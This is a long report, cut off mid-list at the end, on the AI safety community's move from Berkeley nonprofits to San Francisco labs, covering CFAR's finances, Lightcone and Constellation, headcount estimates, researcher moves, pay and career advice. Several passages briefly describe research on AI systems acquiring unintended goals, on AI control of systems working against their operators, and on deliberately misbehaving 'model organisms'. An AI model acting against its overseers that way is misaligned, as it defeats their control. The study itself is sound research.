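CFAR's finances are weak. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for roughly four months. It set a basic fundraising target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000, the amount it thought it needed to get comfortably through 2026. The higher target is about two-fifths of what Open Philanthropy alone had given it each year under the 2016 grant. CFAR reported in an update on the funding site Manifund that it had fallen short of its goal. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. CFAR had expected to run about four workshops in 2026, but the update mentions only one in January and the next in September.

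CFAR gave up its office, but it still owns a venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, which it rents to other groups. It expected the venue to cost about $285,000 in 2026 and bring in about $200,000 from bookings. Selling the venue would pay for a few years of operations. If CFAR cannot support itself under the new approach, Salamon says she will close the organization rather than return to the old one.

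She also thinks Lightcone has mostly taken over part of CFAR's old job, teaching newcomers the community's vocabulary and habits, and has done it very well. Lightcone's founders were less satisfied with their first attempt at running a place for the community.

### The Lightcone Offices

Oliver Habryka's team opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism or rationality. The team did not yet know whether people wanted an office, so it rented ready-made space from WeWork and had it running in three weeks. FAR (now FAR.AI), AI Impacts and Encultured all had their main offices there. The offices also hosted trainees from SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and people who came to parties.

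Lightcone published its costs when it closed the project. Over a full year they come to about $1.4 million:

| Item | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | $840,000 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $420,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Lightcone's own staff time | $6,250 | $75,000 |
| **Total** | **$116,250** | **$1,395,000** |

That is about a quarter of what MIRI spent in 2022. Between 100 and 140 people had regular access, so the offices cost roughly $10,000 to $14,000 per person a year. Lightcone estimated that its rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because it kept short leases while it looked for a permanent site. A cheaper lease would have saved about $280,000 a year, but Lightcone did not give cost as its reason for closing the offices.

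Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told members in late January 2023 that the office would close, and they closed it on 24 March. They had planned to move it into the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel that Lightcone was turning into a venue, but decided to shut it down instead.

#### FTX and the doubts that came before it

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, and had become one of the movement's main funders. It went bankrupt in November 2022, when it could not return its customers' money, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud. EA and AI safety groups lost a major source of money. The collapse also embarrassed people who had treated FTX's support as a mark of quality. Pace admitted that Lightcone had counted major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX as a sign of good standing when deciding whom to let into the offices.

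Habryka saw FTX as an extreme case of problems common in the wider community, which he thought was too relaxed about honesty and too ready to pursue aggressive plans because a crude calculation of the consequences seemed to favour them. He thought the offices had been worth running only if that community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He no longer believed it was, and he did not want to help it grow indiscriminately.

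The collapse of FTX cannot be the whole explanation, because Habryka had written out a long list of doubts a month earlier, in October 2022. He thought talking about the dangers of advanced AI had mostly made people more excited about building it, and that people worried about AI risk were responsible for a substantial share of the progress towards it. Researchers had told him they thought more clearly once they got away from Berkeley. He also thought EA recruiting was crowding out the rationalist community, and that newcomers seemed to need machine learning credentials before anyone took them seriously.

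Habryka also blamed the offices themselves. Lightcone and Constellation, the other big shared office in Berkeley, had together created an inner circle that people worried about being left out of. Even Habryka, who had founded one of the two offices, worried about this. He had given in to pressure to keep out people who were interesting but socially awkward, which he now considered "probably a terrible mistake".

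Pace had more practical objections. Running an office at one site while building a venue at another used up his time. He also found an office hard to improve, because once you have given someone a desk you mostly leave them alone. He had hoped members would start projects together, but he saw few new collaborations except between people who already knew each other well. Some trainees had spent two and a half months there, and he would have preferred to meet them first at a four-day workshop, CFAR's old format, and then invest in the best few.

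Pace thought the newcomers had changed as well. More of them seemed to have come for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. One person joined the offices to collaborate on a project that was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they meant, the person said they did not know much about him but that a colleague used the phrase a lot.

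Other people in the offices may have had a higher opinion of them. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 members. He learned of benefits he had not known about and became more hopeful about building something similar in future. Habryka suspected that some of his gloom came from disliking a social world that was becoming more professional. That makes him a less reliable judge of whether the offices did harm, but also a useful witness to how quickly the Berkeley scene was changing.

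### Lighthaven

The Rose Garden Inn became Lighthaven, a campus for conferences, residencies and retreats. Manifest, a conference about prediction markets, met there in 2023, and Yudkowsky took part, according to The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025). Lighthaven has since hosted LessOnline, a gathering for readers and writers of blogs like LessWrong, and The Curve, where people with differing views debate the future of AI.

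By early 2025 Lightcone was treating Lighthaven as a priority. A LessWrong reader asked whether Lighthaven was "basically just a higher-production-value version" of the offices, which Lightcone had closed because they might be doing harm. The reader added that perhaps Lightcone had decided the community was all right after all.

Habryka answered that Lighthaven differs from the offices. It charges for most things, which removes much of the reason people have to flatter a host who gives away something valuable and chooses who gets it. It has only about 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team, while the offices had given more than 100 people more or less permanent access. It mainly hosts programmes that come and go. He also said that it selects what it supports more carefully, yet is less closed off because it holds large events with people from neighbouring communities.

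The Lightcone team added in a follow-up comment that it had never decided physical meeting places were unimportant, and had only come to regret the particular community in which it first invested. In January 2023 Pace had already said he would rather run "an ongoing festival" of events, workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers, and Lighthaven is close to that.

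The answer is convincing about incentives and scale, but weaker on the doubt that had troubled Habryka most, that a stronger AI safety community might speed up the building of dangerous AI. A venue with 15 residents can still strengthen that community through its conferences, and charging for them does not change their effect on AI development. Habryka's reply is essentially that he now feels good about the people and programmes Lighthaven supports, and he may be right, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

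### Constellation

Constellation is now the main place where people from different AI safety groups work side by side. In 2022 it was an office that Redwood Research ran for itself and its guests. It has since become an independent nonprofit, the Constellation Institute, on Shattuck Avenue in downtown Berkeley. It occupies five floors of an office building according to its job advertisement for a *Site Operations Lead*, or four according to another version of the advertisement.

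In another job advertisement, *Program Coordinator (UX)*, Constellation said it hosted more than 200 people a week from dozens of organisations, and hundreds of other researchers on shorter visits each year. About 40 people worked in the Lightcone Offices in a typical week in 2022. Constellation had a reason to choose a flattering number because it was recruiting, but some exaggeration would not account for the whole gap. It lists 33 staff of its own, including an executive chef.

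People outside Constellation also regard it as the centre of the field. *Open Thread 406* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, described it as an office building that hosts much of the Bay Area's AI safety ecosystem. In September 2026, during a public argument over whether to slow AI development, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it as a hub for people who fear that AI could end humanity. Xataka's Spanish article *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad*, based on that report, called it the movement's nerve centre.

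Constellation's stated strategies include finding talented people and placing them in influential jobs across the AI safety field, which CFAR's workshops did on the side and on a smaller scale. Its Astra Fellowship pairs emerging researchers with senior advisers. Fellows pay nothing and spend their time doing research, whereas newcomers to CFAR's workshops in 2015 typically paid $3,900 for a long weekend of classes on reasoning. Constellation also runs a visiting fellowship of three to six months for people already working full-time on AI safety, and in the summer of 2026 it added a three-month residency for generalists. It also gives new organisations office space and practical help.

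The same staff also support the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship, which the two labs use to bring in new researchers. Constellation says that dozens of people from its past programmes have taken safety jobs at METR, Redwood, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the American and British government institutes. It does not give a figure for each employer, so we can't tell from this what share went to the San Francisco labs. Still, a Berkeley nonprofit now helps the labs recruit, whereas its equivalent in the 2010s recruited mainly for MIRI.

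### San Francisco

The San Francisco gatherings that journalists have described are smaller and less formal. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, about the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, mentioned a tight-knit community of AI safety advocates who discuss grim scenarios at happy hours across the city. *Pomáhají na svět superinteligenci*, in the Czech weekly *Respekt*, described an evening in a shared San Francisco office, with cheese and alcohol-free wine. A little over a dozen people came at the invitation of Vishal Maini, a technology investor, for a ninety-minute "tactical brainstorming" on how to survive the coming years. In the invitation, he asked them to accept as at least plausible that, within three to five years, AI might automate much of office work or humans might no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet.

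Government researchers have also come to the city. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, announced an office there. The institute said in *Announcing our San Francisco office* that it wanted to hire more top talent, work closely with its American counterpart and see more of the wider AI research community. Because the institute is based in London, the office added to AI safety work in San Francisco without taking any from Berkeley.

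EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference series, already met in San Francisco in the 2010s, so its meetings there are poor evidence of a later shift from Berkeley.

The labs do attract some events to San Francisco. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (October 2026) reported on a Sunday picnic at China Basin park. Dony Christie, a community organiser in the AI safety scene, chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wondered why people from the two labs could not meet there and "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came over the afternoon, fewer than CFAR puts in one house for a workshop. They worked for start-ups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups. One guest argued that safety was an engineering problem, while another, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, wanted all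 development of advanced AI to stop.

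## Did researchers leave the Berkeley nonprofits for the San Francisco labs?

Some researchers left the Berkeley nonprofits for the San Francisco labs, but far too few to fill the labs' safety teams. Others moved from the labs to the nonprofits, and the best-known departures of these years were from one lab to another. The newer Berkeley nonprofits also hired more researchers than MIRI had on staff.

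The evidence comes from headcounts and individual careers. Headcounts cover the whole field, but outsiders estimated them from websites. The careers of individual researchers are easier to check, though mostly well-known people leave a public record of when and why they moved.

### The 2025 count

The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety research in September 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

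He began with a list of about 70 organisations that do technical work. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. For large companies, he relied more on research agendas and papers, and counted only teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. This leaves out engineers who work on safety part-time. He published the whole list, and a reader noticed that it included one organisation twice.

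His entries for organisations still active in 2025 add up to 604 FTEs. The San Francisco labs have 55 of these, or 9%: 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. Google DeepMind has another 30. The four best-known research groups among the newer Berkeley nonprofits have 60:

- METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has 31.
- FAR.AI has 15.
- Redwood Research has 10.
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work, has 4.

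The training programme MATS (formerly SERI MATS) and Constellation add 38 more, although many of their staff support other people's research. That brings the total for the newer Berkeley nonprofits to 98, or 16%, excluding university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which has 10.

McAleese counts no current technical researchers at the older Berkeley nonprofits. He lists 10 at MIRI but treats its research as having closed in 2024, and he also lists MIRI among the advocacy groups, with 5 full-time equivalents. CFAR is on neither list. About 70% of the field worked elsewhere, at universities, start-ups, other nonprofits and government bodies. The largest single employer was the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50.

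McAleese also drew a curve of the field's size since 2010, but it is little use for dating a shift because he assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. The curve puts the field at about 50 people in 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

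MIRI had six research fellows in 2017. If the field had about 30 people in those years, MIRI employed roughly a fifth of it. Six people would be 1% of the field in 2025, so MIRI would have lost almost all of its share even if nobody had resigned and it had never given up a research programme.

### Were the labs undercounted?

Several readers thought McAleese's estimates were too low. One was surprised at how few researchers he had estimated for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed that DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. A third pointed out that McAleese had raised his estimates for earlier years each time he revised them, and thought that if the pattern held, the true number was probably 1.5 to 2 times his estimate. McAleese conceded that he might have underestimated teams that were growing quickly.

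Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gave a much higher estimate in March 2026. The labs had declined to tell Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, how many people they employed on safety, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed. It found 119 of them at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure.

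Much of the gap is a matter of definition. Glass.ai deliberately used a broad one, according to the full column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. It counted people who keep AI products secure or try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also counted some staff with generic job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Few of these people would have joined MIRI in 2015. The three largest labs still told Olson that the estimates were too low, though none offered a better number, and Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

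Olson gave no separate figure for OpenAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of her column, puts it at about 200, and xAI at two or three, but doesn't identify who counted them. These figures allow the shares to be recalculated. The table below compares McAleese's own numbers with two alternatives, one that doubles all three lab teams, as the most pessimistic reader's guess would suggest, and one that uses the Glass.ai total. The other rows keep McAleese's numbers.

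| Employer | McAleese, 2025 | Lab teams doubled | Lab teams as in Glass.ai, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco labs | 55 (9%) | 110 (16%) | about 319 (36%) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 (5%) | 60 (9%) | about 54 (6%), including xAI |
| Older Berkeley nonprofits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer Berkeley nonprofits | 98 (16%) | 98 (14%) | 98 (11%) |
| Everyone else | 421 (70%) | 421 (61%) | 421 (47%) |
| **Total** | **604** | **689** | **about 892** |

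The last column relies on a weak source for OpenAI. Without that source, the Glass.ai numbers show only that the San Francisco labs had between 13% (Anthropic's 119 alone) and 42% (all 373) of the total.

The last column also overstates the labs' relative size, because it applies a broader definition to them than to everyone else. Constellation, for example, lists 33 staff of its own, while McAleese counts 18. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, put the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs in a passing EA Forum comment, without explaining the figure. If he is right, the 319 people at the San Francisco labs would be 8% to 16% of the field, counting both technical and non-technical work.

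The size of the labs' lead over Berkeley depends on what counts as safety work. In 2025, the two San Francisco labs had about as many people doing full-time research in areas such as alignment and interpretability as the four main Berkeley groups. The labs have several times as many people if the count includes everyone who makes AI products safer to use. On any of these counts, at least as many people work outside both groups as inside either one.

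### People who left MIRI

MIRI was too small for its departures to change these totals much. Even if all ten researchers McAleese counts there had gone to Anthropic, they would make up a quarter of his figure for Anthropic's safety team and about a twelfth of Glass.ai's. Of the two former MIRI researchers whose moves are documented well enough to follow, only one went to a lab.

Evan Hubinger had come to MIRI from a lab, OpenAI, where he was an intern working with Paul Christiano. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, posted on the Alignment Forum at the end of 2019, he wrote that MIRI would be the easiest and most convenient place to continue his research in the near future. MIRI was keeping most of its results private by then, but he intended to publish anything he did not think posed a meaningful risk. He also fully expected to keep collaborating with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and several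 academic groups.

On 5 January 2023 Hubinger announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after three years as a research fellow at MIRI. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, he wrote that he had nothing in particular against MIRI, did not endorse everything Anthropic did, would continue his theoretical work, and had not changed his beliefs about AI safety in any substantive way. His main reason for moving was that he thought things were "heating up". He later added an offer to talk to anyone who wanted help thinking through a job offer from Anthropic. He now leads what he describes as Anthropic's alignment stress-testing work, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety methods.

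He wrote this statement for former and future colleagues, so it is likely to be polite. But his account fits his record, since he had worked on the same problems at OpenAI and at MIRI, and he kept working on them when he moved again.

Buck Shlegeris also spent years at MIRI before going to Redwood Research, which he now leads. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd cited him and Hubinger as people without doctorates who learned a great deal at MIRI and then came up with important new lines of research. Hubinger's was an analysis of how a trained system could end up with goals its developers never gave it. Shlegeris's was AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are working against the people who run them. Shlegeris stayed in Berkeley when he left MIRI, and his kind of research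 also stayed there, at least at first.

No lab hired the Agent Foundations team as a group when it left in 2024. Some of the staff who left in 2020 may have joined OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic in its first months, but a handful of engineers would barely affect the figures above.

### People who left the labs

Some researchers went from San Francisco to Berkeley, and people who made that move founded two of the newer nonprofits. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, the year Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic, and started ARC. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, ran a project there that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 the project separated from ARC and became METR, now the largest of the Berkeley research groups by McAleese's count. Christiano moved to government in 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute appointed him its head of AI safety.

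Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and set up the AI Futures Project, a small Berkeley group that writes forecasts of how AI will develop. McAleese counts five staff there. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, resigned later that year. Memorandum, a newsletter, reported that he had objected to limits on what he could publish. He then founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

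The US government has since tried to recruit from the same pool. In April 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, nearly became head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #166*, regretted that the appointment had fallen through, because he thought Burns would have been excellent.

More people left the labs in 2026, but often in protest and without saying where they were going. Mrinank Sharma, who ran Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, quit in February, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned shortly afterwards. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week. It is too early to tell whether several of those who left will join Berkeley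 nonprofits, which could reverse the flow between the two cities, at least for experienced people.

Christiano, Barnes and Kokotajlo were senior enough to start organisations, so each of their moves shifted more than one job across the bay. METR alone has roughly three times as many staff as McAleese reports for MIRI.

### From one lab to another

The move that drew the most attention did not involve Berkeley. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike. The company promised the team a fifth of its computing power and gave it four years to solve the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

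Leike said that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". MIRI passed the second remark on to its readers in June 2024. Leike had joined Anthropic before the end of May. He planned to continue his OpenAI work on helping people supervise AI systems whose output they cannot easily check, using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and getting AI systems to do alignment research. He now co-leads Anthropic's alignment science team. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic that August. Sutskever started his own company.

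People also continue to move in the other direction. In February 2026 OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic for a senior safety job it had advertised with a salary of $555,000, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026).

These moves changed which lab had the stronger safety team, but they didn't increase the total at the San Francisco labs or take anyone from Berkeley. They help explain the impression that the field's best-known people were all ending up at Anthropic. Leike and Schulman both came from another San Francisco lab, arriving within about three months of each other, and Hubinger was already at Anthropic.

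### Where newcomers went

The labs may have grown mainly by hiring people who had never worked in AI safety before, and MATS is the best place to look for these newcomers. It started with a pilot of five participants, including Kidd, and had trained 446 fellows by January 2026. Fellows spend about three months doing research under an experienced mentor, many of them in Berkeley, and about three-quarters stay for an extension of six months or more. Roughly 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers.

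MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have helped found a start-up in the field. Kidd said that the 80% counts people in long-term positions, but that some of them are independent researchers living on grants. The figure is nearly useless for tracking who moved where, because a researcher at Anthropic and one at METR both count as successes.

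In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were doing. Seventy-two people answered, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% said they were working on making AI more capable.

People who have left a field are less likely to answer its surveys, so the true shares are probably lower. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not respond. If none of the 85 had stayed in AI safety, the share still doing alignment work would be 36%, not 78%. The true share is presumably between the two, and closer to 78% if MATS's later numbers are roughly right.

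A reader asked what percentage of alumni had gone to the labs, in any role. MATS answered that people on the labs' safety teams had mostly described themselves as working on alignment, and that it was looking into where each alumnus had ended up and would share the results separately. Some individual answers give partial evidence of where people went. One person was about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which builds "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. Another was working with MIRI's Agent Foundations team, shortly before the team left MIRI. MATS reported that of three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, two were at Anthropic, both working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

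A PhD student went from MATS to the Anthropic team led by Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher. About ten years earlier, Scott Garrabrant had gone from a summer programme in the Bay Area to MIRI. Neither of them left a Berkeley nonprofit. But Hubinger was a frequent MATS mentor, and when he moved from MIRI to Anthropic, some of the people who wanted to work with him went to Anthropic instead of MIRI.

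A newer survey doesn't settle how common this is. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS heard from 123 alumni, most of them from recent groups, and it gives results for 106 of them. It warns that people who answer such surveys tend to be the engaged and successful ones. Its table of outcomes lists 81% of the 106 under "frontier lab", including every member of the most recent group, and 95% under "AI safety org". MATS says that these columns record the type of current employer, so most of the 106 seem to work for both types at once, though some may have counted a job on a lab's safety team under both headings. But in its summary, MATS says that 50% to 80% or more work at an AI safety nonprofit or company, which is hard to reconcile with 95%. Because these figures do not fit together, the table does not prove that four-fifths of MATS graduates work at labs.

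MATS also interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025, who described two kinds of safety job at the frontier companies. Researchers test new ideas, and MATS graduates can compete for those posts. Other staff build safety measures into products, which takes years of software experience, and the labs mostly fill these posts from their own engineering teams, according to MATS. Glass.ai's larger total probably includes many of these engineers. An engineer who transfers within Anthropic to make Claude harder to misuse, for example, joins AI safety without first working or training in Berkeley.

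The interviews also help explain why newcomers could not just choose where to work, and why much depended on who was hiring and how fast. Organisations of every kind said they had too few senior people to supervise junior ones, so they mostly hired people who needed little help. Kidd said about 7% of applicants got into MATS, and he thought the figure for Anthropic's fellowship was about 2%.

### Growth in Berkeley

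The newer Berkeley nonprofits have been hiring too, but unevenly. According to Kidd, FAR.AI and MATS both double their staff every year. METR grew from a project inside ARC to an organization of 31 people in about three years. ARC kept to theory and remains small, with four researchers.

Redwood seems to have shrunk. ES and Vaidehi's guide to the Bay Area put its team at about 30 in the summer of 2022, and McAleese put it at 10 three years later. The two figures may not count the same staff, since McAleese was trying to count only people working on technical safety. But even with a generous allowance for that, Redwood would be no larger than it was before AI control made it one of the best-known groups in the field. A group of ten can shape a debate, so headcount may be a poor measure of influence, for Berkeley groups as much as for the labs.

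The labs grew faster. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, with one manager supervising 18 people. That is far above the field's overall growth, which McAleese puts at about 21% a year for technical staff. Kidd was speaking off the cuff, and no team can triple for long, so his figure describes a year or two of rapid hiring rather than a permanent trend.

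McAleese's list dates Anthropic, Redwood, ARC, MATS and Constellation to 2021, FAR.AI to 2022 and METR to 2023. Except for those at OpenAI, none of today's safety jobs at these organizations and labs existed on either side of the bay in 2020. The people who hold them now can't all have been hired away from a Berkeley scene that employed a few dozen researchers at most.

### The best fit

The figures best fit growth on both sides of the bay, at different speeds. This explains why the 2025 count was nearly even, with 60 researchers at four Berkeley groups and 55 at the two labs, and why the labs lead when safety work is defined more broadly. It also explains MIRI's fall from perhaps a fifth of the field to nothing, since most of that drop would have come from the field's growth.

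The labs probably pulled ahead mainly because newcomers chose to join them. The hiring managers' account and the example of the student who joined Hubinger support this, but the evidence is thin. If MATS published the employer of each of its 446 alumni, with the year they started, anyone could check.

Staff moving from the older Berkeley nonprofits to the San Francisco labs is the weakest explanation for the shift. Hubinger made that move, and some of the people who left MIRI in 2020 may have too. But Christiano, Barnes and Kokotajlo went from OpenAI to Berkeley and founded organisations there.

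## Why did the labs become more attractive and more esteemed?

The usual explanations for why newcomers joined the labs are that the labs had the large models and computing power, that they paid well, that people worried about AI thought they should be where companies build it, and that career advisers sent them. Access to models is the best explanation for researchers who run experiments. The other factors probably mattered too, but most of the evidence on them dates from after the labs had begun to pull ahead.

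### Research that needed large models

In the 2010s a MIRI researcher could do good work with a whiteboard. Around 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI began using a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They asked people to compare two of a system's attempts at a task, then trained the system to produce more of what people preferred. They first used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Dario Amodei, who oversaw the project, wanted to try it on language next, but OpenAI's language model was too weak. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted one "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values".

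He and his colleagues therefore built bigger models. According to Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3, which came out in 2020, on all ten thousand of the advanced chips that Microsoft was about to supply. At the time, doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten a luxury. Only a few rich companies could train a model like that. Outsiders could use some models once they were on sale, but needed a lab's permission to study unreleased ones.

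80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit close to effective altruism, makes the same case for taking a safety job at a lab, where a researcher may get stronger models, more computing power, better tools for experiments, more information and stronger colleagues. The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing what safety researchers inside and outside the labs achieve with the computing power they have.

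Some cases don't fit this pattern. Redwood, a small Berkeley nonprofit, made AI control a research field. OpenAI's Superalignment team was inside a lab but still struggled to get the computing power the company had promised it. Theorists need few chips, so computing power cannot explain why any of them would move to a lab.

The balance shifted toward the labs when it did because MIRI had judged its own main programme a failure by the end of 2020, and researchers outside MIRI were increasingly studying language models. This work was easiest to do at the companies that owned the best models.

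### Pay

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a job advertisement from March, lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. At about the same time, *Member of Technical Staff*, from the nonprofit METR, listed $286,000 to $503,000 for research jobs in Berkeley. The bottom of METR's range is 18% lower than Anthropic's, but the top is slightly higher. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* adds that the range covers only base salary and that METR would consider paying exceptional researchers much more.

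METR used to pay far less. In a copy of an older advertisement from April 2025, METR offered $158,000 to $276,000.

| Job | Date of advertisement | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000, plus equity |
| METR, research | About March 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, research | April 2025 or earlier | $158,000–$276,000 |

Both ends of METR's salary range rose by about 80%, and its lowest salary is now higher than its highest used to be. Part of the increase may come from a change in the job, because METR had merged several research posts, including a senior one, into one advertisement. But the most likely reason for most of the increase is that METR competes with the labs for the same people.

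Job sites list different pay for Anthropic. A late-June copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) on Fast AI Jobs lists $350,000 as both the bottom and the top of the range. The site's median for research engineers, based on 89 salaries, was $300,000, which is close to METR's lowest salary.

The larger difference is equity. The *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement offers it on top of salary but does not give an amount, while METR has no shares to offer. METR does have one advantage in hiring from abroad. METR (2026) tells applicants for an engineering job that it can probably sponsor an H-1B work visa outside the annual cap, while most companies have to enter a lottery.

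These figures cannot show that pay started the shift, because they date from at least four years after Anthropic's founding and there is no comparable set for 2021. Pay may do more to keep people at the labs than to bring them there. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", since pay packages often reward staying for at least the first few years and some people stay longer than they think they should.

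Equity also creates a conflict of interest. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one commenter particularly wanted him to refuse shares, because it might one day matter that people could see he had nothing to gain. Another replied that a warning can be more convincing when it goes against the speaker's financial interest.

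### Being there when it happens

Many people in AI safety think the labs are building something that could kill everyone, so to join one, they need a reason to think their presence would make that less likely.

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company that mostly ignores the risk of misaligned AI but employs ten people who take it seriously. They have little money or influence. Their proposals have to be cheap, use little computing power and cause their colleagues little trouble, or the company will undo them. They could still collect evidence of danger, install some safety measures and do alignment research. Shlegeris runs Redwood, so the argument has support among the Berkeley nonprofits as well as at the labs.

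Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in November 2025, after nearly seven years, to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he thinks a leading lab is unusually well placed to set good standards for testing, publish evidence of alarming behaviour and support regulation. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that this comparison also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

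Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building AI far smarter than people. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would let Anthropic or its rivals try to build it. One reader said his post read like a full justification for refusing the job, and suggested that he work for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight than the first reader did.

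The objection that a newcomer has little influence fits his case least well. A critic who always advises engineers against working at the labs argues that the labs keep sensitive information for senior staff, that an employee can blow the whistle only once, and that there may never be one clear moment to do it. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, saying that the hope of changing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there.

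Carlsmith had a specific task and an established reputation, and he negotiated in advance what he could publish. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but not his other writing. A recent graduate is unlikely to get such terms. The argument for being inside a lab is therefore weakest for newcomers, who probably supplied most of the labs' growth and would need other reasons to join.

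### The dispute over career advice

80,000 Hours published its guide to lab jobs in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024. Its recommendation is now "it's complicated". The guide favours jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, policies for releasing models safely, and protecting models from theft. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, marketing, and research that makes models more capable, unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leaders.

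Besides the research advantages, the guide says lab jobs are "prestigious" and build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and a name that impresses later employers. But it warns that colleagues may change an employee's mind for bad reasons, and that governments and independent evaluators may distrust someone who still holds shares in a lab. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, because the company presumably expected the person it hired to do the job better than the next candidate, which is worse if the work is harmful.

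The advice has become more cautious. The first version, from 2023, said that "many" lab roles had high potential to reduce risk, while the current one says "some". Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events since the original article had made the organisation more concerned about lab jobs.

80,000 Hours also has a conflict of interest, which its guide discloses. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both San Francisco labs.

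#### The case against Anthropic's founders

In 2025 a critic on the EA Forum argued that the safety community should stop treating Anthropic as a company that puts safety first. In the critic's view, its leaders had always acted as "moderate accelerationists". The main steps are these:

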